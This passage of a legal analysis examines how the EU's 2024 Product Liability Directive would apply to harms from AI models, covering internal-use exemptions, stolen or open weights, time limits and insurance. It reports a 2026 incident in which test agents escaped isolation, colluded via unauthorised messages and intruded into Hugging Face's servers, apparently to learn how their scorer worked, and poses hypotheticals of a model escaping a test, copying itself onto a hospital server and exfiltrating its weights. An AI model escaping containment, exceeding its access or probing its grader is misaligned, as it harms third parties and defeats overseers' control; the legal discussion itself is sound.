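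The main dispute would be over proportionality. Developers could argue that liability can't make them remove a defect nobody can find, and that insurers can't price an unknown danger. The state could answer that a developer still decides how much to spend on research, how widely to release a model at first and how much access to give it. Those decisions affect how many people an undiscovered flaw can hurt. A developer that first supplies one small electricity company might learn of the flaw from a local power cut before it can cause an outage in three countries.

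The experience of Finland and Luxembourg doesn't settle the insurance question, because insurers might react differently if several large countries excluded the defence for the same few companies. A state could strengthen its case by limiting the exclusion to death and personal injury, where victims most need compensation.

The state must send the Commission its proposed text, explain how the text meets the conditions, and then wait six months unless the Commission gives its opinion sooner. The opinion isn't binding, so the state could go ahead even if the Commission objected. The Commission could take the state to court, though, as it did the United Kingdom.

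The exclusion would remove only one obstacle for claimants. The families in PATHOGEN would still have to show that the failed safeguards made the model defective and that the failure made a difference to the attack. In OUTAGE, the exclusion would not make any of the €9 billion in business losses recoverable.

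## Models used internally and never sold

The defences discussed so far concern released products. In INTERNAL MODEL, an unreleased model escapes from a test and 30 hospital patients die. The developer will rely on Article 11(1)(a), which exempts a manufacturer that neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

The 2024 Directive may cover a model that a company uses only internally. The developer has to rule out both placing the model on the market and putting it into service, and either can happen without a public launch.

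A company places a product on the market when it first supplies the product on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. If the developer lets five Spanish banks try the model for a month without charge, it has probably placed the model on the market and so lost the exemption, even though the public has never heard of the model. Lending the model to a government institute for safety tests is a closer call, because the institute is examining the model and isn't obviously a customer.

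### Products that a company makes for itself

Article 4(10)(c) of the Directive defines "manufacturer" to include anyone who develops or produces a product for their own use. Under Article 4(9), if nobody has yet placed a product on the market, its first commercial use in the Union counts as putting it into service. Together, these definitions mean a company can be liable for a product it built for itself and never offered to anyone.

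Recital 26 gives lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples of products that may go into use without first reaching the market. If a furniture company builds a forklift for its own warehouse, it puts the forklift into service when it starts using it to move pallets. A visiting lorry driver injured by the forklift can claim if it was defective. Software is also a product, so the same rule applies to an AI company in Dublin that uses an unreleased model to control the fire doors in its offices. If a defect in the model locks a visitor in a burning room, the company can't avoid liability on the ground that it never sold the model.

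Using a model counts as putting it into service only if the use is part of a commercial activity. A student who trains a model at home to sort holiday photos doesn't meet this condition, and a university group doing basic research probably doesn't either. An AI company that uses a model for its own bookkeeping does, because bookkeeping is part of running a business.

The developer has to prove the exemption in Article 11(1)(a), which matters because only the developer knows who ran the model, when and for what. Article 2(1) limits the Directive to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so the developer might try to shift the burden by arguing that the families must first prove that one of these events took place. But Article 11(1)(a) would then have almost no effect, since any claimant who satisfied Article 2(1) would already have disproved the exemption.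 In any case, the families could use the disclosure rules to ask for the model's usage records.

### The hospital that made its own fluid

The main ruling on in-house products is the European Court of Justice's *Veedfald* (2001), which interpreted the 1985 Directive. In November 1990, Henning Veedfald was due to receive one of his brother's kidneys at a Danish hospital. After surgeons removed the kidney, staff flushed it with a fluid to prepare it for the transplant. The fluid was defective, an artery in the kidney became blocked, and the kidney became unusable. Another hospital's dispensary had made the fluid, and the same local authority owned both hospitals.

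Under the old wording, a producer was exempt from liability if it had not "put the product into circulation". The authority argued that it had made the fluid only for internal use, that Veedfald had never intended to buy it, and that it had never left the "sphere of control" of the dispensary and the doctors. A Danish regional court dismissed his claim, and on appeal the Danish Supreme Court asked the European Court of Justice what the exemption meant.

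The court rejected the authority's argument. It read the exemption strictly, as it reads all exemptions from product liability, and said that this one mainly covers cases in which someone other than the producer takes the product out of the manufacturing process. The exemption also covers private use and uses the producer did not intend, such as use before the product is finished. The fluid fit none of these cases. It didn't matter that the fluid stayed inside the hospitals, because a patient has to enter a hospital's sphere of control to be treated there. The hospital could have bought the fluid from a supplier, and the court saw no reason to treat the patient differently because it hadn't.

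The authority also pointed out that taxpayers funded the hospitals and that Veedfald had paid nothing. The court held that making the fluid still had an economic and business character. Recital 26 of the 2024 Directive now gives a similar example of products made for a publicly funded service.

The medical-device newsletter Clinica covered what appears to be this ruling. Its article *European Court makes firm ruling on in-house manufacture* said the ruling would affect every device and diagnostic that hospitals make for their own use. That is a fair reading for hospitals, but it is harder to apply to an AI laboratory. The court was asked about a specific medical service, and its reasoning about the sphere of control depended on the patient having to enter that sphere. The 30 patients in INTERNAL MODEL went into their own hospitals, not the developer's laboratory, and the developer had not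 made the model for them. Also, the fluid in the court's case was finished and staff were using it for its purpose, whereas the developer in INTERNAL MODEL is still testing.

The families can still use the ruling's general approach, under which a company can't rely on the exemption merely because its product stayed on its own premises, and a court has to interpret any doubtful wording against the company. They may not need the part of the ruling about the victim coming onto the premises, because the 2024 Directive replaced "put into circulation" with two defined events, and neither definition requires the victim to have entered the manufacturer's premises or received anything from it.

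### Where the developer ran the model, and for what

Whether the developer in INTERNAL MODEL can use the exemption depends on facts the patients couldn't have known. No court has yet applied the new definitions to AI, so most of the answers below rest on legal argument.

| How the developer ran the model | Is the developer exempt? | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| For everyday business, on servers in the EU | No | The text settles it |
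| For everyday business, on servers abroad, by staff in the EU | Probably not | Good argument from Recital 13 |
| In a test of an unfinished model, on servers in the EU | Probably | Argument from *Veedfald* |
| In a test abroad, from which an agent reached EU computers | Probably | Argument about where "use" takes place |
| In a test of a released model with fewer safeguards | Uncertain | Depends on what counts as the same product |

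The first row repeats the forklift example. In the second, the servers are in Oregon, but employees in Dublin use the model every day to write code. The Directive covers cloud software (Recital 13), and a cloud service is used where its user is, wherever the servers are. The company has therefore probably put the model into service in the Union.

### Whether a test is a use

The families could argue from the 2024 Directive's wording that running a test is a use, and that an AI company runs its tests in the course of business. The AI Act defines putting into service in terms of an AI system's use "for its intended purpose", and the Directive leaves those words out. The AI Act also expressly excludes research, testing and development before release, and the Directive has no such exclusion.

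The developer has the stronger argument that a real test of an unfinished model does not put it into service. If a test counted as the first use, a factory that boils each kettle once before packing it would be putting every kettle into service, and the expiry period would start before anyone could buy one. Under Recital 50, a product normally leaves the manufacturer's control when the manufacturer places it on the market or puts it into service, which doesn't describe a laboratory test. *Veedfald* also excluded some uses during an unfinished manufacturing process.

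The company's claim to the exemption is weaker if it has also used the model for other work. Suppose engineers in Dublin use the model for six weeks to write the company's own software, and it escapes during a security test in the seventh week. A product has only one first use, and this model's came six weeks before the test. The company could reply that it retrained the model just before the test and so made a new product. The success of that argument would depend on how much the retraining changed, and a court should be wary of letting a company renew its exemption every time it adjusts a model.

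The developer intended to use the model, even if it never intended the model to enter a hospital network. It might also cite *Veedfald*, which mentioned uses contrary to the producer's intention, but entering the network was a result of the use, not the use itself. Similarly, if the furniture company's forklift rolls through a wall and injures someone in the street, the company still intended to use the forklift, though it didn't intend the accident.

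### An agent in Oregon and a hospital in Lyon

The fourth row of the table is the hardest case. The developer runs the test in Oregon and nobody in Europe has access to the model, but the agent breaks into the network of a hospital in Lyon. The families need to show that the developer used the model in the Union.

The families could compare the agent to a remotely controlled machine. An operator in Toronto who steers a crane in Rotterdam is using the crane in Rotterdam, and the families would say that an agent giving commands to computers in Lyon is operating in Lyon. They could also argue that the cloud examples in Recital 13 make the servers' location irrelevant.

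The developer would answer that the model stayed in Oregon, even though the crane is in Rotterdam. A chemical plant in Basel can leak into the Rhine and kill fish in Germany, but nobody would say its owner uses the plant in Germany. Article 4(9) refers to first use in the Union, not to damage there. Recital 13 does little to help the families, because it concerns how people receive software, and nobody in Lyon received any.

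The developer's argument seems stronger if the agent reached Lyon on its own. It would be much weaker if the developer had sent the agent to work on a French client's network and the agent had moved from there into the hospital's, because the developer would then have chosen to use the model on European computers and may also have supplied it to the client.

The agent might also copy itself onto the hospital's server and keep running there, in France. That would be the families' strongest fact, but they would still have to explain how this was use "in the course of a commercial activity", when the only business running the model had been trying to keep it in Oregon. They could argue that the developer's test was a commercial activity and that the copy was continuing it, though a court might think that stretches the definition.

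### A released model with its safeguards off

Companies also test models that they already sell, often without the usual filters. If such a model escapes, the families will argue that the developer had already placed it on the Union market, so the exemption doesn't apply, wherever the test took place. The developer will argue that it sold only the filtered model and used the unfiltered one internally.

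The families can reply using the rules on substantial modification. Under the Directive's fallback test, a change to a released product is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. If removing the filters was not a substantial change, the families can argue that the tested model was the product already on the market. If it was substantial, they can cite Recital 40, under which a product substantially modified through a software update counts as newly released at the time of the modification.

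The developer's best answer is that both halves of this argument overlook what counts as a "product". Under EU product law, a company normally places each individual item on the market separately, even if it has already sold others of the same type. A car company that takes one car off the production line for crash tests hasn't placed that car on the market, even if it has sold 50,000 others. On this view, the copy in the test was a separate item that no customer ever received, and Recital 40 concerns changes to products that have already been released.

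The comparison with cars is awkward for hosted software, though. If testers used the same installation as customers and simply switched off the filters for their own account, it is hard to identify a second item separate from the one customers used. The developer's argument is stronger if the company had copied the model to a separate test system. Whether 30 families receive compensation could therefore depend heavily on how the company's engineers had set up the servers, which is an unsatisfying basis for the decision. Even if the families won this point, they would still have to prove a defect in a model whose filters the developer had deliberately turned off.

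### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

An incident similar to INTERNAL MODEL, but without the deaths, happened in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet reached it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

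OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research who worked with METR, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged unauthorised messages and that about 700 of these took part in the attack. They concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

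Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. According to a fuller account from Hugging Face's side, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content involved was five datasets that seemed to relate to the tests the agents were taking. The agents also read some operational records of search queries. OpenAI adds that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

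If all this had happened a year later, after the 2024 Directive had begun to apply, Hugging Face could not have used it to claim the cost of rebuilding servers and hiring investigators, because it is a company. The files would not have given it a claim either, because the agents mostly read and copied them rather than destroying or corrupting them, and the company used them professionally.

Any one of these points would defeat the claim before a court had to consider the exemption for unreleased products. Removing that exemption from the Directive would therefore not help Hugging Face.

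The exemption would matter to a different victim, such as a retired teacher who kept the only copy of her birdsong recordings in a private dataset on the platform. If the agents had wiped the recordings, she might have had to pay a specialist to recover them. She is a natural person, the data are private and the loss is a recognised kind, so her claim could depend on which model wiped the recordings and where OpenAI was running it.

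Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported the company's first account, which mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. That term suggests OpenAI planned to release the second model to customers. In its August report, OpenAI instead described it as an internal research prototype that the company had never intended to release and that only a few of its staff had used. The prototype was responsible for most of the intrusion.

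GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part. Agents running on it executed code on one Hugging Face server, copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one and read ten protected rows of another. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 at the time, but the agents in the test ran without the classifiers and other safeguards that customers' versions had. (OpenAI also mentions another unreleased model, related to its later Astra model, but that one acted against OpenAI's own systems several days after the intrusion.)

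If the research prototype wiped the recordings, OpenAI would have a good claim to the exemption. It could say that it had made the model for research, was testing it, and had never supplied it to anybody. The teacher could point to the employees who had used the model before the test, but research on a prototype looks more like making a product than using a finished one. If GPT-5.6 Sol wiped them, and OpenAI had sold that model in the EU, she could argue that OpenAI had placed it on the market long before. The dispute would then be over whether the unfiltered copy was the same product.

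The location is harder to establish. OpenAI describes the test environments as isolated virtual computers "in the cloud", which doesn't identify a country, and refers to Hugging Face machines in four regions without naming the regions. If the agents ran in the United States, as one might guess for an American company, the teacher would first have to find out whether any of the Hugging Face machines were in Europe, and then argue that acting on them is use in the Union. The technical report describes commands and a control script running on Hugging Face's servers, which is more like the leak into the Rhine than the crane in Rotterdam.

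The argument that the script was itself software, which OpenAI developed through its agents and which was first used on Hugging Face's machines, would face two objections. OpenAI neither asked for the script nor knew about it, and *Veedfald* excludes uses contrary to the producer's intention. Treating everything an agent writes as its developer's product would also make the developer the manufacturer of every program that a customer's agent produces, which the lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended.

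### Stolen weights

A model can also leave a laboratory through theft. The thief needs the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters.

Suppose the criminal in PATHOGEN steals the weights of an unreleased model instead of buying access. The exemption exists for almost exactly this situation. Under Recital 49, an economic operator should not be liable if it proves that another person caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the operator's will, and *Veedfald* treats covering such cases as the exemption's main purpose. The developer hasn't supplied the model to anyone, and the thief's use of it doesn't count as use by the developer.

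The defence under Article 11(1)(a) does not depend on how careful the developer was. It protects a company that kept the weights of a dangerous model on an unprotected server as fully as one that secured them well. The families would have to rely on national fault law, where the unprotected server would be their best evidence.

A cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, but only if the vulnerability is in the product. Claimants might call the poor security a defect in the model, but they would need to point to a vulnerability in the model itself. If someone steals a drill from a factory's unlocked storeroom, the factory has a security problem, but the drill is not defective.

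If the developer was selling access to the model before the theft, the exemption is less secure. The model has left the manufacturing process, so Recital 49 no longer describes what happened, and the dispute over whether each copy is a separate product comes up again. If the thief stripped out the safeguards, the developer would also have another defence. The defect arose after release, and the developer no longer controls the stolen copy because it can't send updates to a copy it can't locate. The families would have a stronger case if the danger came from something the thief hadn't changed.

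An employee who leaks the weights against the company's wishes is probably also a "person other than" the manufacturer, although a court might hesitate to find this if the leaker was the chief executive.

Recital 49 doesn't fit a model that copies out its own weights, because the recital requires another *person* to have caused the product to leave. But the exemption in Article 11(1)(a) depends only on whether the manufacturer placed the product on the market or put it into service, and a recital can't add a requirement that the article lacks. The families in INTERNAL MODEL could still argue that the manufacturer is responsible for an escape because nobody outside the company intervened. That is a reasonable reading of the recital, and it fits the idea that a business should bear the risks of what it makes.

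### Models that a developer gives away

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Developers of these "open-weight" models may hope to rely on the exclusion in Article 2(2), but it covers only free and open-source software that is also non-commercial.

A model with openly published weights may not count as free and open-source software. Recital 14 describes such software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve it. Many developers publish the weights but keep the training data and training code private, and some licences forbid certain uses. A claimant could argue that such a model is free but not open source. The developer could reply that people can run and retrain the model with the weights alone, which is the purpose of openness. The recital doesn't clearly answer the question because it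 was written for ordinary programs, where the source code is all there is to share.

The second part is likely to decide more cases. A university or non-profit that publishes a model is normally not engaged in a commercial activity, and putting the model in an open repository doesn't change that. A company that publishes a model is in a different position, even if it charges nothing. Recital 14 mentions charging a price and collecting personal data as signs of commercial supply, so a company that does neither might say that it is outside the Directive.

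Recital 26 treats products that a company gives away in a sponsoring campaign as having an economic character, and companies often release free models for a similar reason. If a company publishes a small model to attract customers to its larger paid one, the free model is part of its business. A court could still accept that a company published a model purely for research, for example an old one with no commercial value, but the company should have to explain its reasons.

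Suppose a Dutch university publishes an open-weight model with weak safeguards, and the criminal in PATHOGEN downloads it. If the release was non-commercial, the families have no claim against the university under the Directive, even if the defect was obvious. They also have no claim against a hobbyist who removed the remaining safeguards and posted the result for free, because a person who substantially modifies a product becomes a manufacturer only by making it available or putting it into service, and both require a commercial activity.

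But if a Belgian company builds the university's free model into a paid laboratory assistant and the criminal uses that, the company is liable for defects in the model (Recital 15). Article 14 allows recourse only against others who are liable under the Directive, so the company can't use it to recover the compensation from the university. The company therefore has good reason to test the model before selling the assistant.

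A company that hosts the university's model and sells access to it is harder to classify. If it presents the model under its own brand, it counts as the manufacturer. If it adds an interface and filters, it has probably built its own product with the model as a component. If it offers the model unchanged under the university's name, it might be only a distributor, which can normally escape liability by naming the manufacturer or its own supplier within a month of the victim's request. The company could then name the university, which the families couldn't sue under the Directive.

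The host might also argue that the Directive doesn't apply to the model. Article 2(2) excludes open-source software "developed *or* supplied" outside a commercial activity, and the university developed the model non-commercially. Taken literally, this would let any company sell open-source software that was developed non-commercially without being liable for it. Under Recital 14, however, the Directive should apply when someone supplies such software for a price. The lawmakers wanted to protect people who share software without doing business, and a host that charges for every answer doesn't need that protection.

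If the university were in Canada, the families could sue the host directly, unless the host persuaded the court that the model was outside the Directive. A host that first supplies a product from outside the EU on the EU market is an importer, and an importer is liable alongside the manufacturer.

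## Time limits and models already released

Even a strong claim under the 2024 Directive can come too late. The three-year limitation period in Article 16 depends on what the injured person knew, but the expiry period in Article 17 runs from the product's release and lasts ten years, or 25 for some injuries.

### Three years from knowledge

The three-year limitation period starts on the day the injured person knew, or should reasonably have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company liable for it. If they couldn't yet have known one of these, the period has not started.

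This helps when investigators need years to trace a disaster to its source. Suppose the attack in PATHOGEN happens in September 2028, and an inquiry reports in May 2032 that the criminal got past a particular model's filters. The families knew about the deaths in 2028 but couldn't have known about the defect or the developer until the report came out, so they have until May 2035 to sue.

The developer might argue that newspapers had named its model in 2030. A court would have to decide how much an ordinary bereaved person should have inferred from the coverage. An early headline might not be enough to start the limitation period, because a person can know that a criminal used a model without knowing that the model was defective.

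National law determines what pauses or restarts the three-year limitation period. Under the Representative Actions Directive, a pending collective claim for compensation must either pause or restart it for the consumers the claim covers.

It is less obvious when a person knows about damage that keeps getting worse. The Court of Justice dealt with this in *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-338/24), a March 2026 ruling on the 1985 Directive, which has almost the same three-year rule. Dilworth (2026) sets out the facts in *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD*. A French woman, LF, received a vaccine in March 2003 and reported symptoms from 2004. In 2008, medical examinations revealed macrophagic myofasciitis, a muscle disease. She first applied to a compensation board for medical accidents, which dismissed her application after experts concluded in 2016 that they couldn't establish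 a link to the vaccine. She sued the manufacturer in June 2020, and two French courts held that she was too late. France's highest civil court disagreed because, in its view, the three years cannot start while nobody can say when a progressive illness will stabilise.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that view. According to its *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026), the time limit starts when the damage has "definitively become apparent", even if it later gets worse, provided the victim also knows or should know of the defect and the producer. Member States may let a victim who has already won compensation claim more if the illness develops. A survivor of PATHOGEN with scarred lungs therefore shouldn't wait to see how bad the scarring gets before suing.

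### Ten years from release

In Recital 57, the European Parliament and Council justified the expiry period by arguing that products age and safety standards rise, so it would be unreasonable to hold a manufacturer liable forever. Linklaters' *CJEU clarifies time limits under the EU Product Liability Directive* adds that a fixed end date helps keep the risk insurable.

Because the ten years run from the product's release, they can end before any damage happens. Suppose the company in OUTAGE releases its agent on 1 March 2027, and the rare combination of error messages that makes the agent shut everything down first occurs on 2 March 2037. Households with spoiled food would have no claim, although they could not have sued earlier. The families in PATHOGEN would have the same problem if the inquiry took until 2038. They would still have three years to sue under Article 16, but their right to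 compensation would already have ended under Article 17.

The 25-year period applies only if the "latency of a personal injury" prevented the victim from suing within ten years. Recital 57 describes injuries whose symptoms, according to medical evidence, are slow to emerge. If a faulty AI agent that controls ventilation exposes a family to fumes in 2029 and one of them develops cancer in 2045, the extension should apply.

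But the extension applies only when the injury itself is slow to appear. If the agent in OUTAGE cuts the power to a patient's breathing machine in March 2037 and she dies that night, her family is too late to claim, even though the flaw had been hidden for ten years. LF probably wouldn't have qualified either, since she had a diagnosis within about five years of her vaccination.

LF also argued that the ten-year limit violated her right of access to a court under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Liability for Vaccines* (2025), the court's adviser, Advocate General Medina, thought that applying the limit unconditionally to progressive injuries was contrary to the Charter. The court upheld the limit, reasoning that victims of progressive illnesses will probably see definite signs of damage within ten years and that suing stops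 the period from running.

For that reason it distinguished *Howald Moor v Switzerland* (2014), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the family of an asbestos victim whose time to sue had run out before he could have known he was ill. The households in OUTAGE are closer to that victim than LF was, because their loss arose only after the ten years had passed. They could try the Charter argument again, but it might fail because lawmakers have since considered late claims and extended the period only for latent injuries.

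Suing the wrong company can also use up the ten years. In *O'Byrne* (C-127/04), a British boy's family sued a vaccine's UK distributor and later tried to put the French manufacturer in its place. According to the New Law Journal's *Practice & procedure* (2010), the later stages of the case established that a claimant can't pursue a producer after ten years unless they began proceedings against it within that period.

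The new wording may be more generous to claimants. Article 17 requires proceedings against "an economic operator that can be held liable", where the old text said "the producer". A family that sued the importer of an American model in year nine could argue that the lawsuit also preserves their claim against the developer.

### One model, four end dates

If a developer releases a model in the EU on 1 March 2027 and substantially modifies it on 1 June 2030, a new ten-year period starts for the modified version under Article 17(1)(b). The original period continues for damage that the original version caused.

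| Type of damage | Caused by the original version | Caused by the modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Property or data, however late the loss appears | 1 March 2037 | 1 June 2040 |
| Personal injury with prompt symptoms | 1 March 2037 | 1 June 2040 |
| Latent personal injury | 1 March 2052 | 1 June 2055 |

A claim fails once either of the two periods ends. If the original version has been silently corrupting a family's photo archive since 2028 and the family first opens the files in May 2037, they are two months too late to sue, because the 25-year period does not apply to lost data. If a doctor diagnoses a latent injury caused by the original version in February 2051, the patient has about 13 months to sue instead of three years.

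The modification may also leave a flaw unchanged. If the flaw injures someone in 2038 through the modified version, the developer could argue that it dates from 2027. The argument should fail, because Article 17(1)(b) restarts the period for the product as a whole. The exemption for flaws in parts that a modification did not affect protects only companies that modify someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control.

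The result could be worse for the victim if another company had made the modification without the developer's consent. That company could use the exemption, and the developer could argue that its own ten-year period ended in 2037. The victim might then have nobody to sue under the 2024 Directive, even though the modified product was only eight years old.

### Which changes make a new product

Under Article 4(18), courts look first to product safety law for the threshold for a substantial modification. If that law sets none, the fallback test from the previous section requires that the change both go beyond what the initial risk assessment foresaw and alter or increase the danger. Recital 39 would treat a change in the product's risk profile as enough, but the article is the binding text.

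For downloaded software, the threshold may come from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's regulation on the security of digital products. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. Its definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Guidance*, covers changes that affect compliance with the act's essential security requirements or alter the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that, according to guidance the Commission adopted in July 2026, software that users access only remotely usually falls outside the act. The AI Act has its own definition, but it covers AI systems and mainly concerns the high-risk rules. A hosted general-purpose model will therefore often come under the fallback test.

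That test closely follows the Blue Guide, the European Commission's guidance on product law. CMS's *2022 Blue Guide* explains that, under this guidance, software updates are generally comparable to maintenance, but an update substantially modifies a product if it changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way not anticipated in the initial risk assessment.

A security patch that closes a hole in a model's filters is maintenance, so under Recital 58 it does not change the original expiry period. This holds even if the developer patches the model every week for ten years.

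Further training is harder to classify. Training a model to write shorter answers doesn't add a hazard, but training it on laboratory protocols might, if it can then guide a beginner through work it used to get wrong. New tools can also add a hazard without any training. If a developer lets a chat assistant run commands on its customers' computers, the assistant can shut down a server, when before it could only explain how. Unless the developer had assessed that use before release, adding the tool looks like a substantial modification.

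The ten years restart only if the change was unforeseen, so a developer that predicts in its first risk assessment that later training may improve the model's biology skills can argue that they don't restart. Oddly, a developer that predicted nothing is exposed to liability for longer. Courts could reduce this advantage by requiring the assessment to have considered the particular change, not just the possibility that the model might improve. The prediction would also weaken any later defence that nobody could have discovered the danger.

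Under Recital 40, a substantial modification can result from an AI system's continuous learning, and the new product dates from when the modification "is actually made". This rule is easy to apply to an upgrade with a release date, but a model that learns a little from each day's work may not have become a different product on any particular day. The claimant would need records of the model's behaviour over time, and the two sides would probably choose dates years apart.

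The Directive also doesn't specify how to treat 200 small updates when none is substantial alone. The developer would compare each version with the one before, while a claimant would compare the latest version with the original. The claimant's comparison fits the text better, because the fallback test refers to the product's *original* performance, purpose or type. The claimant's method would also stop a developer from avoiding a new expiry period by dividing one large change into many small ones.

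### Models released before 9 December 2026

Under Articles 2(1) and 21, a product already on the EU market before 9 December 2026 stays under the 1985 Directive, even if the damage happens years later. That includes frontier models launched in the EU in autumn 2026. Only a release in the EU counts, so a model released in the United States in November 2026 but not in the EU until January 2027 comes under the 2024 Directive.

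A person injured by an older model first has to persuade the court that software is a product, which the old law left in doubt. Claimants can point out that the 1985 Directive covered "all movables" and the Commission told the European Parliament in 1988 that this included software. They can also cite Recital 13 of the new Directive, which says that software's status should be "clarified", suggesting that the old law already covered software.

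Developers would reply that the 1985 text mentioned electricity, which it would not have needed to do if intangible things were already movables. Their argument is strongest for hosted models, because the customer never receives anything resembling a movable. The Court of Justice has not decided the question for standalone software, so families harmed by a model released in autumn 2026 could lose before a court examines its filters.

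Even if the families won that argument, the old law would give them less protection than the new one. It has no 25-year period for latent injuries and none of the new rules on disclosure and presumptions. It also lets a developer argue that the defect came from a later update, even one the developer made itself. In Germany, the old €85 million cap on liability for personal injury would still apply. If all 10,000 deaths in PATHOGEN came under German law, the cap would allow an average of €8,500 per death, and less if survivors were also compensated.

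A substantial modification can bring an old model under the new law. If a developer launched a chat model in October 2026 and gave it control of customers' computers in March 2027, the modified model would probably count as a new product from March. Someone injured by the original model in February would still have to rely on the 1985 Directive.

People may also be able to use the 2024 Directive when another company builds an old model into a new product. Suppose a company launches a tutoring app in 2028 that runs on a model from October 2026. The app is a new product, so an injured user can claim against its maker under the Directive, including for defects in the model. The model's developer could still argue that the old law applies to its own product.

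### One release or many

All of these dates depend on whether a developer releases a model once or releases it again to each new customer. For physical goods, the item-by-item rule behind the crash-test example comes from the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), according to Sorena's *Blue Guide concepts*. A kettle designed in 2020 but first sold in 2027 therefore comes under the new Directive and has its own ten-year time limit. The guide is a reasonable place to start because the Directive's definitions come from the same body of product law (Recital 12).

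Software has no obvious equivalent of the individual kettle. In *Placing software on the market*, an Eclipse Foundation mailing-list discussion, one contributor argues that each download is the product. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must keep documents for ten years after placing a product on the market. If the first sale of a program started that period for every later copy, a company that sold the program for 12 years could discard the documents while still selling it.

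In its July 2026 guidance, the Commission takes the opposite view. As Orrick explains, a version of a program is placed on the market when the manufacturer first supplies it, and later downloads of the same version count only as making it available. Variants with different components, configurations or functions are distinct products. The guidance concerns a different act and is not binding even for that act, but the act uses the same basic notion of placing on the market as the 2024 Directive.

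Whether a model version is released only once or again with each subscription could decide a case. Suppose a model launches in the EU on 1 October 2026, a customer subscribes on 1 February 2028, and the model injures her on 1 December 2036. If the version has only one release, the 1985 Directive applies and her right to sue under it expired two months before the injury. If her subscription was a separate release, the 2024 Directive applies and she can sue until 1 February 2038.

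*O'Byrne* gives the developer some support. Arnold & Porter's *ECJ Rules on Manufacturer Liability* (2006) explains that the claimant wanted the ten years to start when the vaccine left the distributor. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that circulation begins once the producer has finished making the product and it has started on its way to the public in its final form. The court wanted objective criteria because the rule exists for legal certainty. A finished version of a model leaves production only once, and its launch date is more objective than millions of subscription dates.

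The subscriber could reply that the court was discussing vaccines, and that each dose leaves the factory on its own date. She could also argue that a developer that keeps selling an old model shouldn't get a fixed end date, because a kettle maker that keeps selling an old design doesn't get one for all its kettles.

The Commission's approach is more likely to prevail for hosted models, because courts would otherwise have to decide whether a monthly renewal, or even each new conversation, starts another ten-year period. The subscriber's argument is stronger for downloaded models, because each customer receives a separate copy. Neither *O'Byrne* nor the Commission's guidance settles the question for the 2024 Directive.

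A claimant who is too late under either directive may still be able to sue for fault. In *Sanofi Pasteur*, the Court of Justice confirmed that victims can bring such claims under national law if they rely on wrongful conduct. Dilworth gives the example of keeping a product in circulation despite known defects, and expects the ruling to hold under the new rules. A developer that kept selling a model for years after learning of a dangerous flaw could face a claim after the ten-year limit, if the national time limit for fault claims had not also run out.

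## Whether the money would be there

Suppose the families in PATHOGEN sue in time and win. If their losses average €300,000 for each of the 10,000 deaths, they come to €3 billion, and the health insurers' €750 million for treatment brings the total to €3.75 billion. One of the largest technology companies could probably pay that. A start-up with €500 million in assets could pay about 13 cents for every euro it owed, and less if a bank with security over those assets collected first.

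### Liability without a ceiling

The 1985 Directive let Member States cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The cap could be no lower than 70 million ECU (which the euro later replaced one for one), and Germany set its cap at €85 million. Copies of a model version are identical, so a single cap could apply to all the deaths and injuries that version caused.

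Article 15 of the 2024 Directive removes the option of a liability ceiling, and the Directive's annex lists no successor to the old article on ceilings. The German federal government's bill dropped the ceiling for new products, and according to A&O Shearman, the German parliament left that change intact.

Removing the ceiling on liability increases what a company can owe, but the Directive doesn't ensure that it can pay. Manufacturers, including companies that release frontier AI models, don't have to buy insurance, hold reserves or contribute to a fund. By contrast, EU law requires car owners to have injury cover of at least €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per victim, depending on the country.

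Motor insurance will help some victims of AI. If a self-driving car injures someone because its navigation service fails, the German government expects the car's insurer to pay and then claim the money back from the companies responsible. The victims in PATHOGEN and OUTAGE have no insured driver to claim against.

Article 20 requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance, but the first report isn't due until December 2030.

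### Developers outside the EU

The Directive probably covers software developers outside Europe even if they deliver their products purely digitally, although DIHK (2025), the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, complained that it doesn't. Article 8 makes a manufacturer liable wherever it is based, and Recital 13 covers software however a company supplies it. The German bill departs from the Directive's wording on one exemption so that a foreign manufacturer can't argue that it released its product only abroad and an importer brought it into the EU.

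Collecting the money is harder. A French judgment has no automatic effect in California, so the families would have to ask an American court to recognise it. The Directive is meant to spare victims this step by giving them "an enforceable claim" against somebody in the EU. Under Article 8(1)(c), that can be the importer, the authorised representative or, if there is neither in the EU, the fulfilment service provider. Any of them can be required to pay the full amount and can then seek reimbursement from the manufacturer.

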